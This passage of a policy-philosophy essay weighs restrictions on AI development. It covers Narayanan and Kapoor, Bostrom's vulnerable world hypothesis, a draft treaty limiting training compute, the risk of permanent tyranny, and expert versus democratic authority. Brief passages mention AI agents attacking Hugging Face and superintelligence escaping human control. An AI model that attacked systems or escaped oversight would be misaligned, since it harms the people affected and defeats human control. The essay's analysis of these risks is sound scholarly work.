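Resilience also has a limit, because people can recover from a catastrophe only if they survive it. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes making harm less likely when a shock comes, as well as recovering afterwards. Even so, their programme is most convincing for the kinds of danger that societies have survived before.

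### What the authors have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the 2024 argument. *At a glance*, the guide to their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, covers essays up to August 2026 and still lists the argument among their foundational work. They have become more willing to say which restrictions they could tolerate.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he thought AI's dangers might compel governments to stop companies from selling some products. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that precaution is sometimes warranted, but that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated harm, if it burdens people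 who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

On this scale, they call US export controls on chips a modest intervention. A year earlier, they had listed export controls among the nonproliferation measures that policymakers should reject. They now say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still expect any such advantage to last only months, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They also concede that resilience requires competent government, with legislation, funding and agencies that work together, and that the US federal government is not known for this. This weakens their case somewhat, because the better policy they would choose over a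 crude restriction may never be carried out.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other incidents had become public, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers.

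### Access and concentrated power

Even a well-founded restriction leaves some people with access to the technology. When a government stops the public from using an AI model, the company that trained it still has it, and so do the officials and customers whom the company or the government approves. Exclusive access to a powerful general-purpose technology gives its holders an advantage in business, politics and war, far more than exclusive access to dynamite would give them in everyday life. A liberal who distrusts concentrated power can therefore oppose a restriction without doubting the danger that prompted it.

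Enforcing nonproliferation adds to the worry. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government serious about it would have to control open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones, and would gain continuing authority over what companies may release and researchers may publish. They expect the next powerful technology to prompt the same demands, so that a response to one danger permanently expands state power. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

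The request is fair, though one of their own examples suggests that such demands can narrow as well as grow. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

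Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. A company that gives away a model's weights may earn its money from hosting, services or hardware, and a ban on releasing weights would hurt that business. Restrictions can suit an established developer of closed models, which can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that self-interested companies helped oppose California's AI safety bill. They say that scholars opposed it too, many of them mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. An interested party can have a good argument, but its factual claims need checking, including the claim that open weights put power in everybody's hands. The largest models need expensive computers, so a rival company gains more from a free download than a small school does.

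### Uncertainty on both sides

In a comment on the 2024 essay, a reader of AI as Normal Technology asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, let alone that they are likely to increase the risk, yet the essay makes both claims. The reader accepted their proposal that policies should do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do good if the risk is high. Another commenter imagined a spaceship of giant aliens landing on Earth. We would have no data on the danger they posed, but we would expect the government to keep them away from the population until it understood them better. A third complained that the costs of stopping AI may be enormous and that nobody seemed to be counting them.

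The objection is about more than overconfidence. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful systems has also made a decision, which rests on the belief that the danger is small. People who think those systems may kill them can reasonably reject that belief, and they may ask why a contested belief should justify permission if it cannot justify a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated some of this in a footnote. They wrote that because advocates use high estimates of risk to justify policies that restrict freedom, those advocates bear the burden of evidence and must answer the suspicion that their estimates are too high. Anyone who used low estimates to justify restrictions would face the same scrutiny. Gaus's presumption in favour of liberty supports this position, as do everyday cases. A neighbour who wants to stop you from keeping bees, for example, should have to show that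 the bees are dangerous. Without some such rule, people could block any activity by imagining that it might lead to disaster.

But a presumption in favour of liberty protects people's freedom to run their own lives, and it is much less clear that it protects imposing risks on others. If people have even a prima facie right not to be exposed to danger, as Hansson holds, a developer who endangers them must justify doing so before the government has to justify restricting the developer. Drug regulators already put this burden on the manufacturer. Who bears the burden therefore depends on whether the developer is exercising a liberty or endangering others. The two sides disagree about this, and the footnote assumes that the developer is exercising a liberty.

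Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer. Whoever wants a restriction should first have to show how the harm could come about, using evidence that opponents can examine. This would rule out disasters that are merely imagined. The developer should then have to show that the safeguards are adequate, because it chose to build the system and knows more about it than anyone else. Neither side would need to estimate the probability of extinction.

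The case for shifting the burden is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. Criminal courts presume innocence, even though this frees some guilty people, because we think jailing innocent people is worse. If a government wrongly delays a model for three months, people lose three months of its benefits, which may include lives saved. If it permits a model that ends human control over AI, no later government can correct the error. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged at the start of their essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but they made no allowance for this in their rule about the burden of evidence.

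Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. An agency with the power to approve every new model may never give it up. Irreversible stakes are therefore a better reason for a short, narrow restriction with an end date than for a permanent licensing system. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues for preserving governments' options because nobody knows what the most powerful systems will be able to do or what dangers they will bring. Preserving options is a reason not to wait for proof before acting, but it is equally a reason not to build a regulatory system that nobody can later dismantle.

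The resilience programme has difficulty meeting its own standard here. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to proceed cautiously, stand ready to change course, and avoid policies that could do great harm if their assumptions are wrong. Yet they also recommend promoting competition, including through open model releases, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Since no government can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded, someone who fears superintelligence can reasonably object that this is the kind of policy they tell governments to avoid. For an open-weight model more capable than any already publicly available, the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to release it.

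## The argument that survival can justify extraordinary control

People who would reject constant surveillance or a world government in ordinary times might accept both if the alternative were the ruin of their civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a future invention could leave them with that choice.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

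### The easy bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found an easy way to make one, such as passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

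Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and each explanation would spread the knowledge further. Even if he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it too. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

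This destruction could happen even if very few people wanted it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, so if the police stopped 95 per cent of them, 400 would still use it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

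1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

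Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction, at a level he thought bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control. Someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore accept his argument.

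### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few choose to | Monitoring that stops attackers in every country before they act |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states, gain by striking first | Agreements that states cannot break, with inspections |
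| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain from an action that does slight damage | Global rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Greater caution, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

The last type covers honest mistakes. Bostrom cites the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which scientists predicted would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Experts could therefore cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one.

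Bostrom mentions AI mainly in a note, as a possible case of Type 2a. The leading developer in a race to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a less careful rival. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to solve this problem. He suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could also worsen conflict between states, since modern governments have relied on effective control of their own populations to fight their bloodiest wars.

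Bostrom can agree that a good vaccine would stop an engineered pandemic as well as surveillance would, since he says that a period of vulnerability ends once affordable protection exists. A pathogen that existing vaccines could contain would not be a black ball. But this makes the hypothesis harder to apply, because whether a technology is a black ball depends on which defences exist when it arrives. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience relies on defences usually arriving in time.

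### Ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology because it is unrealistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts this would be enough where attack remains easier than defence.

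Changing motives has a similar weakness. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know whether a new technology would take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation or only one. He concludes that only preventive policing and global governance together would give the world a general ability to stabilise itself.

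To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers that such a system could have other uses.

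The global part of Bostrom's argument is equally harsh. If a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. He adds that the hypothesis does not require the world authority to use only legitimate means, so a superpower strong enough to impose an emergency scheme on everyone else would be sufficient. Rawls, by contrast, holds that power must be justifiable to the people living under it.

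But Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government because they are well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He concludes that the hypothesis provides a pro tanto reason for stronger control, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

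### A treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI and go further by recommending a policy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 they proposed a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They define artificial superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

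Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. They would set a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of existing models. Two open models from 2025 exceeded the 10<sup>24</sup> limit: DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation, and gpt-oss-120B about five times. The ban would therefore cover training runs smaller than those used for models companies had already released, although people could keep using existing models.

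Intelligence agencies and police would verify compliance by searching for AI chips through supply records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

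Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would let developers get around a limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could do with 10<sup>22</sup> operations what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and would no longer need anyone's approval. Eventually a home computer might be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the relevant research, and check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

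Bostrom's Panopticon is a response to a world in which almost anyone can cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues want to act while only a few companies and states could build superintelligence, so that universal surveillance isn't needed later. They also warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive.

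The costs would still be high. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would:

- give up beneficial AI capabilities and America's technological lead;
- burden industry and financial markets;
- risk exposing sensitive information during inspections;
- open some routes to authoritarian abuse.

They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They describe their numerical limits as guesses and admit that covert projects or new methods could defeat the scheme. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend. In November 2025 they saw no political will for such a treaty, so they also proposed reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

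The treaty would also concentrate authority. Its Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the scheme. Countries outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips, and any that pursued superintelligence would face sanctions or, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their work. The mutual veto makes it harder for either government to turn the system against the other, but gives little protection to the billions of people neither government represents.

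### Permanent tyranny as a rival catastrophe

A body able to stop every dangerous project in the world could also suppress every opposition party. Past tyrannies have ended when foreign armies defeated them, when their subjects rebelled, or when a ruler died and the successors loosened control. A world authority with complete surveillance would have no foreign enemies and would detect rebellions at the planning stage. If its rulers could also choose their successors, the tyranny might never end.

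A permanent loss of humanity's prospects counts as an existential catastrophe, so anyone who invokes such catastrophes to justify control must count permanent tyranny among them. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is based only on deaths and GDP, so it could exclude a tyranny that kept its subjects alive and productive. But he defines technology broadly enough to include institutional designs and ideologies, so a perfected system of political control could itself be a black ball in the existential version of his hypothesis.

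Critics can add that such a system would attract people who want power for other reasons, and that its rulers might suppress any invention that threatened their position, including some that would have protected everyone. Bostrom's Panopticon is also a strange defence against AI in particular, because it would let AI watch everybody and alert the police. That seems unwise if the danger is that AI might escape human control.

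In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Oppression radicalises people, so a creeping tyranny would enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, and this would seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He would rather draw people away from totalitarian and apocalyptic beliefs, and map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid developing the catastrophic ones.

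The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the mechanism's importance. If halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more than that. The same point counts against deradicalisation as a remedy. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and defends Bostrom against critics who he thinks have misunderstood him. On his reading, Bostrom's measures become more totalitarian only in proportion to the threat.

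Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and he accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to use it. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and releasing only the information needed for each decision. He also argues that starting a project carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being rushed through in a panic, and that even some net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting, though he does not estimate how large an increase.

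Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing is the greater danger to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Combined with their main argument, this means that superintelligence either escapes control and may kill everyone, or obeys a handful of people who could then rule everyone. Either outcome would be terrible, but the argument assumes that superintelligence is feasible fairly soon. If it is not, the treaty would create new powers and protect people from very little.

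Supporters of extraordinary control point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to. Uranium in large quantities is used mainly in power stations and bombs, and inspectors can track it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many different uses, so inspectors who check what the chips are doing may also learn what their users are doing.

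### What each side would have to show

Suppose, using invented figures, that without controls there is a 10 per cent chance of devastation and a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a treaty that cut the chance of devastation to 4 per cent but raised the chance of tyranny to 5 per cent would prevent more catastrophe than it caused. If the treaty instead raised the chance of tyranny to 12 per cent, it would do more harm than good. People may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Some would prefer any life to extinction, while others think endless oppression could be worse than no future.

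Supporters of control therefore have to show how much danger it would remove. Scher and colleagues say repeatedly that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, but that figure describes the danger, and they acknowledge that the treaty might not prevent it. Supporters would also need to show that the treaty makes tyranny less likely than the race it would replace. Scher and colleagues argue that it does, but they do not compare the likelihoods in detail.

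Opponents similarly have to show that the controls make lasting tyranny more likely than it would be without them. Showing that a tyrant could misuse the controls is not enough, since a tyrant could misuse an unregulated superintelligence too. Lesser abuses also count against the controls, but people can correct those as long as courts and elections survive.

### If the hypothesis is merely possible

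Bostrom says the strength of the reason for stronger control is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If the probability is one in a thousand, the reason is about 500 times weaker than if it is one in two. Someone who knows only that the hypothesis is possible therefore has a reason of unknown strength. Our survival so far is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might have nobody left to record it. But the possibility of permanent tyranny is also a reason of unknown strength against such control, so choosing between the two requires a rule for deciding without probabilities.

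Bostrom doubts that we would respond quickly once a black ball came into view, which is a reason to act now. Everyone knew about the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, while the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms. A global surveillance system would take many years to build, but an easy method of mass destruction might give only a few hours' warning.

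This is a reason to prepare, but it could justify too much if the danger remains unspecified. A government that keeps a surveillance system on standby against an unknown invention can never learn that the system is unnecessary, because there are always more inventions to come, so the system would have no natural end date. Under the test proposed earlier, whoever wants a restriction should first show how the harm could come about, and no one can do that for an unknown invention.

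Specific dangers can justify some controls. Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to start with partial measures in the fields most likely to produce a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In biotechnology, these measures include background checks for people in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a synthesis machine. A government can defend such rules by describing how a particular pathogen might reach the public, whether or not a black ball exists.

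A register of large AI chip clusters is easier to justify than a decades-long ban on AI research. The register would affect relatively few owners, and without it a later government might be unable to enforce a halt even if the evidence of danger had become overwhelming. A legislature could give the register an expiry date, but the officials who compiled it would still know where the chips had been.

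## Whether knowing more gives experts a right to decide

Someone has to run a register of AI chips, or a treaty that limits their use, and the obvious candidates are people who understand AI. The idea that experts should also make the decisions is old. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose owner is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned how, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, take over the ship and feast on its stores. A true navigator has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors would call him a useless stargazer.

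Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose owner stands for the people and whose sailors stand for the politicians. The comparison is most persuasive when the stakes are high, because passengers on a real ship would rather not vote on how to avoid the rocks. But a navigator's training doesn't cover which port the passengers want to visit, or how rough a crossing they would accept to arrive a day early. Plato expected his philosopher-rulers to know what is good for people as well as how to achieve it, and few AI researchers claim to know both.

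### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate when people would conform better to the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. A hiker, for example, has reason to avoid avalanches. If she would avoid them more reliably by obeying the mountain rescue service than by judging the snow herself, the service has authority over her about snow.

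Raz also requires that acting on the right reasons be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. *The Service Conception* calls this the independence condition. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do and still have no authority over whom they marry. Preventing a pandemic clearly meets the condition, but an adult's choice about whether to confide in a chatbot may not.

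On this view, authority varies with the person and the subject. A testing agency might have authority over a start-up that cannot check its own models for dangerous knowledge, but not over a large developer whose staff understand their model better than the agency does. An authority can also help people without knowing more than they do, by enforcing a common limit they all want, such as the forty-hour week.

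*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Someone might agree after considering a panel of engineers that would run a city's water supply better than the elected council. The residents would drink cleaner water if they obeyed the panel, but they could still complain that nobody gave it the job.

### A right to competent decisions

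In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. The first ignored the trial, the second believed bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted him for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these juries has authority over the defendant, even if he is guilty. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions, or through decisions made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people.

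He extends the principle from juries to officials and then to voters. Since voters choose who controls the police and the army, he thinks people should have to show some competence before they vote, perhaps by passing an exam on basic social science and the candidates' policies. He calls this a moderate epistocracy.

Brennan claims only that incompetent people should not rule, which leaves open whether experts or anyone else should. By his principle, it would be wrong for a minister to ban an AI model after reading one alarming article. The principle does not strictly apply to a company that releases a model carelessly, because the company forces nobody to do anything. But one of his reasons for the principle, that exposing people to undue risk is unjust, does apply. He compares a negligent jury to a doctor who prescribes a drug on the advice of a witch doctor reading letters in alphabet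 soup. The doctor acts wrongly even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund agrees that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

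Estlund illustrates this with religion. Suppose one religion is true. If knowledge gave people authority, its believers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who doubted them in good faith. He thinks this doubt blocks the believers' claim to rule even if the doubters are mistaken.

Estlund's test is that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He leaves the list of disqualified views open, but it includes those of crazy or vicious people, such as racists who think they have a right to rule other races. Estlund draws on a similar test by Rawls and here applies his own to the choice of who decides. A citizen who thinks an AI law is foolish may still have a duty to obey it if the procedure that produced it passes the test.

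Estlund uses the jury to explain how a procedure can have authority even when it gets things wrong. A jailer who believes a verdict was mistaken still should not free the convict. But a verdict decided by coin toss would not deserve much respect, even though a coin toss is fair, so a trial's authority depends partly on its tendency to find the truth. To have authority, democracy must likewise do better than chance and be the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view, but it need not be the most accurate procedure of all.

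The economist Bryan Caplan pressed Estlund on this in 2006, when they debated in Cato Unbound whether a panel of economists should have the power to review what majorities decide. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund replied that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates know best, and that this was enough to defeat the panel's claim, whether or not he shared their doubts. He conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people as much as a panel would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

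Brennan accepts Estlund's test and concedes that a voter exam may fail it, because reasonable people will disagree about where competence begins. He thinks such an exam would still be a smaller injustice than subjecting people to incompetent rulers. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund has not refuted the case for every form of rule by the knowledgeable, though it agrees with him that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority.

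### When nobody can show that they know

A shipowner who knows no astronomy can still judge a navigator by whether he brings ships home. No one has a similar record of guiding a society through the arrival of machines more capable than people. AI experts can demonstrate related skills, such as training a model or finding a flaw in its safeguards, but it is much harder to show that these skills make someone good at predicting a catastrophe.

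This weakens Raz's case for obeying experts. His thesis depends on whether people would in fact do better by following someone's directions, and that could be true without anybody being able to tell. So it is little help to a legislature when one distinguished scientist recommends a halt and another says a halt would be a disaster. His argument from coordination still holds, because it does not require the authority to predict anything.

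*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts' authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and only if obeying the experts does not leave those people with much the same problems. Someone who cannot judge how dangerous AI is may be no better at judging which expert to trust.

Brennan's principle holds up better, since gross incompetence is easier to recognise than foresight. We can say that a regulator who ignored the test results decided badly, even if we don't know what the right decision was. But the principle doesn't settle what to do when two careful, well-informed people disagree, as they usually do over AI. His exam would not help much either. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) points out that an exam cannot test whether people are motivated to vote morally, which it counts as part of political competence. An exam in machine learning couldn't test motives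 either, and many who passed would own shares in AI companies.

Estlund's objection to expert rule gets stronger under deep uncertainty, because there are more good reasons to doubt any particular expert. In one of his arguments, as Brennan reports it, a reasonable person could worry that the people who pass a test of knowledge share some prejudice or blind spot that outweighs what they know. The people who best understand the most capable AI models tend to work for the companies that build them, and some outside researchers chose to study the dangers because they were already afraid of them. A reasonable person could suspect either group of bias without being able to prove it.

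Deep uncertainty is a problem for Estlund too. If nobody knows how dangerous AI is, a vote on whether to halt it might do no better than a coin toss. He can reply that he is defending a whole system of government, which makes many decisions and in which public discussion exposes at least some bad arguments. That seems right, but democracies are reliable partly because voters can dismiss a government that has made a mistake, which they can't do if the mistake kills them.

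### Which risks are worth taking

Suppose all the experts agreed that a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths. They would still not know, as experts, whether faster cures for cancer were worth that risk. The answer depends on how we compare lives lost with lives saved, and on how far we may endanger some people to help others.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that researchers on existential risk often build such judgements into their definitions. In his early work, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable, equitable human life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to a combination of three views. Transhumanists see value in developing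 humans into something more capable, total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, and strong longtermists think concern for the far future should often determine what we do now. Few people hold all three views. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter of respondents to one survey identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

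The criticism has less force against a restriction that aims only to prevent extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree almost everyone wants to avoid. But it applies fully to decisions about how much to give up to prevent it. People who hope technology will overcome the limits of human biology see slowing it down as a danger, while those content with these limits see danger in speeding it up.

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about policies on existential risk and approve them. They give three reasons: the future of humanity is a common project, diverse groups judge better than uniform ones, and voters are unlikely to tolerate extreme measures that sacrifice living people. The second reason rests partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of individually better ones. In that model, everyone uses the same measure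 of success and can recognise an improvement when someone finds one. People arguing about AI catastrophe often can't recognise one, so the result may not carry over.

The third reason is more convincing, though it depends on what voters fear. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and note that many people complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. But cautious people can still misjudge risks. A country that rejected nuclear power and burned coal instead may have lost lives as a result.

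They object to a small, like-minded group making the choice for everyone else, not to restriction itself. They ask why scholars who fear new technologies so rarely propose stopping them, and they regard bans and moratoria as simpler than fine-tuning the order in which technologies arrive.

### Who writes an AI model's rules

A narrower version of the dispute concerns alignment, the work of making AI models behave as people intend. Someone has to decide what a model should refuse to do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving this to experts in ethics with leaving it to everyone affected. A common argument for the second option is that experts would otherwise coerce users illegitimately. To make that argument work, its defenders have to establish four things:

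1. An AI model's rules can coerce the people who use it.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Experts have no other way to prevent illegitimate coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each claim. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody if its owner can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher's. It might coerce people if everybody had to shop through it. The second claim rests partly on moral uncertainty, since no one can prove that the model's rules are correct. But people who are unsure about morality in general need to explain how they can be sure that coercion is wrong. Experts might also justify their choices with a decision rule for moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by its plausibility.

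Democratic procedures need justifying too. Any vote relies on assumptions about who takes part and how votes count, which some people may reasonably reject. If a procedure accepts only rules that everyone can agree on, there may be too few to control a powerful system. As for the fourth claim, experts could avoid coercing people by ensuring that several models with different rules are available.

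Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgement and public participation may work best, at least for some uses. They are writing about the rules a model imposes on its users, and the argument changes for limits on developing models. A government ban on development plainly coerces people, so the first claim is easy to establish. Letting users choose between many models is a good remedy for an assistant that won't buy meat, but it doesn't remove a danger that any one unrestrained model could impose on everybody.

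### Delegation under limits

Most democracies let experts make some decisions without letting them rule. The US Congress requires medicines to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration judges whether a particular medicine meets that standard. The British government sets a target for inflation, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. An official in either body can answer Estlund's question by pointing to the law that created the job and the legislature that can change it. Voters' consent is roughly equivalent to a patient's consent to a doctor, although voters consent to a whole system at once.

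In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for AI. They would assign different harms and opportunities to different public institutions, whose tasks would include blocking bad actors and maintaining human mastery over new capabilities. They think governments that organise themselves properly don't have to choose between addressing present harms and existential threats. This is plausible when the two concerns only compete for attention. But if one agency wants companies to publish their models' weights to encourage competition and another wants to forbid it for safety, somebody still has to choose between them.

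Delegation works best when outsiders can see how well the experts are doing. Britain publishes its inflation rate every month, and drug trials compare patients who took the medicine with patients who did not. An agency charged with preventing an AI catastrophe would have no comparable measure, since a year without a catastrophe would prove little. Legislators could check that it ran its tests, published its reasons and treated companies alike, but they would have difficulty judging whether its decisions were right.

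Critics also object that legislatures use delegation to avoid hard choices. A law that requires an agency to prevent "unacceptable" risk leaves unelected officials to decide what people should accept, a question on which they have no special knowledge. Legislators could set a numerical limit on risk themselves, but such a limit is of little use under deep uncertainty. A law might work better if it listed the capabilities that trigger a restriction and let experts judge whether a model has them.

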